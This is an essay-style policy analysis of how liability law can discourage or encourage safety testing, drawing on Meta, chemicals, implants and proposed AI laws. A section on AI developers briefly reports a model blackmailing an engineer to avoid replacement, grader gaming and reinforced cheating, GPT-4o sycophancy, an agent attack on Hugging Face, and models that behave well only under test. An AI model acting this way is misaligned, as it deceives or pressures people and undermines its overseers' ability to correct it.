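In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked internal company research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. In September 2025, current and former employees alleged that Meta had responded to the leak by restricting research on sensitive subjects. They said the company advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect the findings, or to describe results more vaguely. Meta called this a false narrative built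 from a few examples, and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division.

According to a court filing by American school districts, in a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts allege that Meta then ended the project and kept the results to itself. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People knew they had given up Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did.

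That weakness is real, but independent researchers have published work that shares it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations. So the flaw was a better reason to interpret the Mercury results cautiously than to abandon the subject.

A firm's internal research can be used against it in court. In Los Angeles in early 2026, a young woman's lawyer, Mark Lanier, told jurors about Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said the survey found that parental supervision made little difference to compulsive use, and that teenagers who had suffered trauma were especially vulnerable. Meta blamed the woman's difficulties on her home life. The jury awarded her $6m from Meta and YouTube, half of it in punitive damages.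 A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375m over child exploitation on its platforms, as Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) recounts.

It is unclear how much the research contributed to the Los Angeles verdict. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that jurors did not find Meta's chief executive credible, which may have mattered as much as any study. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In August Meta agreed to pay $17bn and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

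Lawyers at AI companies could draw opposite lessons from these cases. They could conclude that Meta would have been safer with fewer studies, because plaintiffs would have had less internal research to show a jury. Or they could conclude that Meta got into trouble because it learned of a risk and did too little about it. A company that had never studied its users would still have faced the argument that it should have known about the risk. It isn't clear from the verdicts which lesson is right, because no comparable company without internal research has gone to trial.

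### Chemicals, cars and medical implants

Wagner attributed the lack of safety research on chemicals partly to manufacturers' fear of creating evidence against themselves. Estimates of the gap vary. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, cites a 1998 federal Environmental Protection Agency study of about 3,000 chemicals produced or imported in the largest quantities. The public had no toxicity data on nearly half of them and a full set of basic data on only 7%. The industry's trade association reported full screening data for 47% of the chemicals it studied.

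American law at the time gave companies a further reason not to test. A company introducing a new industrial chemical had to notify the agency and submit any safety data it already held, but it did not have to run new tests. Only 15% of these notices contained health and safety test data. Pesticide and drug makers had to test their products before selling them, and they did.

This pattern fits Wagner's explanation, but Lin also describes reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Testing is expensive, no study can prove a chemical harmless, and buyers may think an untested chemical is safer than one with a known risk. The figures can't separate these motives. They also predate a 2016 reform of the law, so they describe how firms behaved under weak regulation rather than the industry today.

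Lawsuits have sometimes led to the missing research. *The Data Gap* (Cecot, 2020) describes how West Virginia residents sued DuPont in 2001 over C-8, a substance it had used to make Teflon since the 1950s. Nobody had studied its long-term effects on people. After a court let the residents sue as a group, DuPont agreed to fund a $20m study, which linked C-8 to six of the more than thirty diseases the residents had blamed on it. Cecot emphasises that this is rare, because courts usually dismiss such cases for lack of the evidence a study would supply.

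Lawsuits have also helped to start car recalls, according to research that Ramakrishnan cites. This is encouraging for harms that victims notice, such as crashes, especially where a regulator can order a recall. It is less relevant to a patient who doesn't know that a risk score exists.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied how a wave of lawsuits around 1990 over jaw and breast implants affected what firms invented. Some injured patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied the materials, and several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, implant patents fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices.

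The suppliers had earned little from implants and faced enormous claims, so they had good reason to leave. A developer whose model runs inside many small medical products could be in a similar position, and might withdraw from that market instead of testing for learned proxies. But the study counted patents, not safety tests, and a threat to a firm's business doesn't always reduce innovation. In a separate study of CT scanners, Galasso and Luo found that after news reports that patients had received too much radiation, firms developed more technology to reduce the dose. Patients and hospitals already knew about that danger, so ignoring it would not have protected the manufacturers.

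### People avoid knowing even when nobody can sue them

Laboratory experiments suggest that some people prefer not to know, even when they face no legal threat. In a typical design, a participant chooses between a larger and a smaller payment for herself. Her choice also affects what a stranger receives, and she can find out how by clicking a button, at no cost. If she clicks and learns that the larger payment hurts the stranger, she has to choose between being generous and being knowingly selfish. If she doesn't click, she can take the larger payment and tell herself that it may have done no harm.

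Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Letting people avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points compared with telling them the consequences. Participants who chose to find out were also more generous than those who received the information automatically, which suggests that some of those who chose to look already intended to act on what they learned.

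These participants were individuals playing for small sums, whereas a developer has lawyers, specialist staff and repeated decisions to make, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate how many companies avoid testing. It does mean that a missing test isn't proof that a company was trying to limit its liability. A product manager who hopes to launch on time may avoid an awkward question without thinking about a lawsuit.

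### AI developers that publish bad news

Leading AI developers often publish findings that make their own models look bad. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. OpenAI took part in the experiments on how sensitive its o3 model was to its grader. It also disclosed its own finding that training had reinforced cheating before the attack on Hugging Face.

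OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) may be the most legally dangerous example, because it gives claimants a clear account of a proxy, a warning and a missing test. It concerns a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its other results looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

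If fear of lawsuits controlled everything these companies did, they would not have published this. But there are several possible reasons why they did:

- **Legal duties** explain only part of it. California's SB 53, with its duty to publish safety frameworks, took effect only in January 2026, after both the blackmail finding and the sycophancy report.
- **Reputation** probably matters more. A company that wants customers and governments to trust it can gain by finding a fault before outsiders do. Embarrassment also costs less when competitors share the problem. Anthropic later ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models from several companies and found the behaviour in most of the leading ones.
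- **Research culture** may lead companies to publish even when their lawyers would prefer silence. Many of their researchers expect to publish and could take jobs elsewhere. Meta employed researchers with similar habits, however, and its critics say that lawyers gained more control over them after the 2021 leak.
- **Tests can help in court.** OpenAI has answered the Raine lawsuit by saying that GPT-4o passed its testing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety records reduce the liability of responsible developers.

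Kierans and colleagues base their argument partly on research in the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of risk management can reduce liability. That research gathered informed opinions about what would happen and did not compare companies that won in court with those that lost. The same paper describes how Japan's nuclear industry, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formally complied with requirements while practicing "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Keeping records helps a firm only if it is willing to record bad news and act on it.

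The kinds of findings developers publish are a better clue to their motives. The blackmail test harmed nobody, so publishing it gave nobody a claim. Developers have more to lose by publishing evidence that a product already in use has injured particular people, and they do so much less often. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack did concern real harm, but the victim already knew it had been attacked. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI made the striking disclosure that an estimated 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But the estimate didn't show whether the chatbot had made those users worse, and OpenAI presented it alongside evidence that a newer model responded better.

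Developers seem willing to publish unflattering research mainly when it creates few new claimants. The economics of liability predicts this, but the pattern isn't strong evidence that liability is the cause, because tests in invented settings are also easier to run than studies of injured users and raise fewer privacy problems.

Published reports also don't show how much a developer left out. If a company publishes ten bad results, it may have found ten or a hundred, and it may have cancelled other tests before they produced any. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about many more losses of control than it made public. The allegation remains unproven, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for any difference, such as security or the small size of some incidents. To find out whether fear of liability stops AI developers from testing, researchers would need records of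 the tests that staff proposed and managers rejected. In Meta's case, the public learned about such decisions only through leaks and lawsuits.

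## What added rules would make it pay to find the fault?

In the running example, testing before release costs the developer $1.8m on average, made up of $1m for the test and $8m for a fix if one is needed. Releasing the model untested costs $1m if victims can trace only one harm in five. Once the model has done half its damage, testing costs $4.3m, because it gives past victims their evidence. A new rule therefore has to be worth more than $0.8m to the developer before release, or $3.3m at that later point, to persuade it to test.

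### Extra damages for not looking

Courts usually award punitive damages against companies that knew about a danger. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalise ignorance too. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages, to the claimant or the government, if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident. In a milder version, it would owe them only if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. It could also owe more if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to check regularly for that kind of risk.

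If one harm in five is traced, the extra award would have to exceed $40m, on top of $50m for the harm itself, before testing ahead of release became cheaper than not testing. For the model already in use, the extra award would have to exceed $165m. Multiplying every award by five would also make testing before release pay, but it would raise the awards against careful developers too. This penalty spares developers that looked for the fault, although the stricter version would still punish one whose serious test missed it. The milder version would again let developers escape the penalty with a token test, which is probably why Ramakrishnan also wants outside evaluators.

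After a catastrophe, he would consider making officers and directors personally liable if the company had employed no such evaluators. This would put the directors' own money at risk, whereas a company can't lose more than it owns. Insurance could easily remove that risk, given how rarely outside directors have had to pay out of their own pockets. A legislature would therefore have to limit what insurers and the company could cover.

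He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer already used. Courts have done something similar without a statute. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. A rule like this would encourage a developer that invents a good test to publish it, since its competitors would then have to run the test too.

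All these penalties apply only if someone wins a lawsuit, so they do nothing about harms that nobody traces. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that they would be enough.

### Making untested firms supply the proof

In a 1997 article on toxic chemicals, Margaret Berger went further and proposed making manufacturers liable for failing to develop and share the information needed to judge their products' risks. Claimants would no longer have had to prove that the product could cause their illness. Under such a rule, a patient could recover damages from the hospital algorithm's vendor because the vendor had never compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health.

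One objection is that firms would pay for harm they did not cause. In the running example, nine out of ten untested models are harmless, but some of the people they score will fall ill anyway. A rebuttable presumption would be fairer, because a developer could clear a harmless model by running the $1m test after being sued. But it would also let developers delay the test until somebody sued.

A court could instead order the missing research. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which the defendant must produce information about the harm. DuPont's $20m study of C-8 came from a settlement, but it shows what such a remedy might achieve. A court-ordered test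 would also fill a gap in the EU's disclosure rules, which cover only evidence the developer already has.

This remedy suits AI better than chemicals because testing a model can be quick and cheap. Testing before release pays if victims can trace more than 36% of harms. If they can trace 20% without help, courts would have to order a test in just over a fifth of the remaining cases to reach that level. But someone needs a reason to ask for the test, and most patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over had none.

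Lin proposes treating the failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance in itself, because it endangers public health and leaves governments and individuals unable to protect themselves. A state could then sue before anyone was hurt. He presents this partly as a substitute for compulsory testing, which he expects would meet strong political resistance and might drive useful chemicals off the market.

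If the only consequence were an order to run the test, a developer could wait for the order. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a state would sue in time to prevent the harm, the court would have to add a penalty of about $7m to the cost of testing and repair before the developer would prefer to test without being ordered to.

Courts may also refuse to extend the doctrine. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465m public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is stronger because it concerns an actual attack.

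### Liability relief in return for testing

Other proposals reduce the legal risk of learning about a product's dangers. Dana's *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (2010) considered nanotechnology, which uses engineered particles so small that they may pass through the body's protective barriers. Little was known about their dangers, and Dana argued that fear of liability might be discouraging manufacturers from finding out, as with toxic chemicals.

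He proposed a federal law giving limited protection to manufacturers that studied their products before and after sale. The law would block claims that a manufacturer had failed to test or monitor its products, but not claims about how it responded to a danger it knew of. Regulators would oversee the research, and the public would have access to the important results. Every manufacturer would have to carry liability insurance, with a subsidy for those that did the testing. The first companies to join might need a further incentive, because some would join only after their competitors had.

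The table shows the effect of two protections for the model already in use. One is a privilege that keeps test results out of court, and the other is complete relief from liability for past harm, which is more generous than Dana's proposal. Leaving the model untested costs the developer $1m on average and gives past victims $0.5m.

| Protection for a developer that tests | Average cost of testing | Past victims receive, on average | Testing is cheaper if victims could trace, without it, more than |
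|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.3m | $2.5m | 86% of the harm |
| Privilege for the results | $2.3m | $0.5m | 72% |
| No liability for past harm | $1.8m | $0 | 36% |

Neither protection is enough to make looking for the fault worthwhile when victims can trace only one harm in five. Even a developer that owed nothing for past harms would save $0.8m by not looking, because if it looked, it would still have to pay for the test and the fix. Dana's insurance subsidy may therefore matter more than the liability relief.

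A subsidy large enough to close that gap would leave victims better off as a group. Without a test, they bear $4m of uncompensated harm on average. With a test and complete relief, they bear $2.5m, because the fix prevents the rest. But all of the gain goes to people the model has not yet hurt, while those it has already hurt lose their $0.5m. A public fund could repay them and would cost much less than the harm the fix prevents.

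Dana recognises that regulators know less than the companies they would supervise, so a company might win relief with very little effort. But he argues that a company must cooperate to get protection, which gives regulators more power over it than they would have in a purely voluntary scheme. Public access to the results would also let outside scientists check the work.

VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a similar exchange in a bill proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican. The bill would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they disclosed information about how they trained and evaluated their models. Such disclosure is useful, and easier to supply than the research that Dana's version rewards, but a developer that had evaluated its model badly could presumably disclose that and still qualify.

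### Keeping audits out of court

American law has no general rule that lets a company keep its safety audits from claimants, though a statute protects some of the tests lenders run to check themselves for discrimination. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, DC, let a hospital withhold the minutes of meetings at which its staff had reviewed a patient's death. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another's work honestly if claimants could read the discussion. Some courts have extended this "self-critical analysis" privilege to other organisations, but many have refused.

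A federal appeals court refused the privilege, for example, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The court held that the privilege, if it existed at all, did not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. It thought companies had plenty of other reasons to hold such reviews, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. That is plausible for a ship, where somebody soon trips over a loose cable and knows whom to blame, but less so for an AI system pursuing a proxy goal, because the people it harms may never find out about the proxy.

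A company can also ask its lawyers to direct an audit and then claim lawyer-client privilege over the results, as Workday successfully did with its bias tests. Privilege protects the results from disclosure even if the company fixes nothing, and it may keep them from the engineers who could fix the problems.

Congress took a narrower approach for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act protects analysis that a hospital prepares for an approved safety organisation, but not the patient's original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's report on its model while giving claimants access to the model and its logs. Claimants could not use the report as proof, but their own expert could repeat the developer's test.

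Victims lose nothing from a privilege if the developer would not have tested without it, because the evidence would never have existed. If the developer would have tested anyway, the privilege in the example moves an average of $2m from past victims to the developer. The case for a privilege is therefore strongest for new kinds of test that few companies yet run. Legislators could also withdraw the privilege from a developer that found a fault and did not repair it, as the lending rules do for likely violations.

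### When the repair becomes evidence

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a claimant can't use that step to prove carelessness, a defect or the need for a warning. The claimant can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. A vendor that switched from predicting cost to predicting illness could therefore keep the switch from the jury, unless it argued that no better target had been available.

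The rule does less to encourage a company to look for a fault. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that it does not cover investigations or reports made after an accident, because these are not repairs. In the running example, evidence of retraining the model would be inadmissible, but past victims could still use the test that prompted the retraining as proof, so the developer's cost would remain $4.3m.

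The rule covers only steps taken after the injury. If a developer retrains its model in June, a patient harmed by the old version in March can't use the change as proof of fault, but a patient harmed in July at a hospital still running the old version can. This risk is smaller for developers that update every copy at once than for those that publish their weights.

Some courts doubt that companies need the protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of later repairs in a strict product liability case. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence of the repair out of one case. That argument is strong when the company already knows about the defect, but it doesn't explain why a company would look for one.

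### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any developer to pay for, so Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200bn catastrophe, besides its 10% chance of causing $50m of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $200m, but a developer with $5bn of assets stands to lose only $5m on average. To make the developer account for the other $195m, a court would have to add $1.95bn to the damages whenever the smaller harm occurred. The developer would then have good reason to spend much more than $1m on testing.

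Weil would base the extra damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The hospital algorithm would probably lead to none, because predicting illness instead of cost does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is a better candidate, because isolating OpenAI's agents better might also prevent a much worse escape.

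But the proposal greatly increases the reward for hiding a near miss. If a developer that stays silent has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, then under ordinary damages it pays $50m for reporting a $50m harm and an expected $10m for hiding it. With the extra award, reporting costs $2bn and hiding an expected $400m, so the advantage of silence grows from $40m to $1.6bn. A large discount for prompt reporting would help. Developers might also train away the small, visible failures without reducing the underlying danger, which would remove the warnings the scheme depends on. Weil has acknowledged this problem and would give heavy weight to the connection between the risk of small failures and the underlying danger.

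The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. The award in this example is 39 times the compensatory damages. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, so punishing one for injuries that never happened seems even harder to defend. A legislature could create the award by statute, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

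### Requiring developers to investigate

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He has since changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are emerging, and he now concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must empower independent parties to check that they do it properly.

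Three states have started to do this for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

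| Law | What the developer must find out | What it must disclose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whether its models could cause a catastrophe, using methods it chooses | Its safety framework, summaries of its assessments, and critical incidents within 15 days | Evaluators optional, but it must describe any use of them |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Its safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
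| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Similar to the other two | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

California and New York mainly make developers disclose what they have done. A developer has to assess its models, but it largely decides which tests to run and which results would be alarming. Incident reports cover only problems that somebody has noticed, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. The Illinois audit could reveal more, depending on whether auditors test the models or only check that the developer followed its own framework.

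New York's law is broader in one respect. Ramakrishnan notes that California's definition of a catastrophic risk lists a few kinds of unsupervised behaviour, including cyberattacks, murder, extortion and theft, while New York's definition of critical harm refers to crimes under the state's penal law in general. But these laws concern very large harms. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, so the $50m proxy in the running example is well below it. The hospital algorithm would fall outside all three laws because its vendor did not train frontier models.

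The fines are also small. Skipping the test before release saves the developer $0.8m. If one of these laws covered the model, a $1m fine would outweigh that saving only if the developer had more than an 80% chance of having to pay it. Reputation and the risk of losing a regulator's trust probably matter more to the largest companies.

In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

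### The SAFE AI Act

The most ambitious federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, combines mandatory testing with liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a full discussion draft on 2 December. Under the outline, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

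Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including company staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

That liability fits the attack on Hugging Face better than most existing law does. It would fit the hospital algorithm poorly even if the bill covered narrow software, because the algorithm's makers intended it to predict cost. The word "unintended" could also cause disputes about how generally to describe a developer's intentions, as happens in negligence with foreseeable harm.

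Liability for unintended actions would not by itself make testing worthwhile for developers when victims can trace few of the harms to their cause. Government evaluators would help more in those cases, because they would look for faults whether or not the developer wanted to know about them. They would need enough skill and access to recognise a model that behaved well only during tests, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

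As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Unlike the AI LEAD Act, neither proposal has a settled text, but both respond more directly to harm from agents.

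### How required tests become evidence of reasonable care

A duty to test can affect lawsuits even if the statute gives victims no right to sue under it. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and so injured someone the law was meant to protect, in a way the law was meant to prevent. A victim of a catastrophe could try to use a breach of SB 53 this way. Someone who suffered a smaller loss would have more trouble, because the developer could argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent only catastrophes.

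Complying with a statute doesn't prove that a company was careful, since a court can find that reasonable care required more. But it helps the defence, much as Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records do. For product liability cases, a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would explicitly list rigorous testing before release among the factors that decide whether a model is defective.

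If a developer promises in a published framework to test for a particular danger and then doesn't, a jury may conclude that it failed to meet a standard it considered reasonable itself. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to promise as little as the law allows. Standards set by a regulator avoid this problem, because a developer can't reduce its duties by describing them vaguely.

An independent audit also makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance. Once an auditor has reported a fault, the developer actually knows of it, and delay in fixing it could lead to punitive damages. Regular audits may also help people harmed by companies that the law doesn't cover. As auditors develop standard tests and the price falls, a court can more reasonably ask why a smaller developer, or the vendor of a hospital risk score, did not run them.
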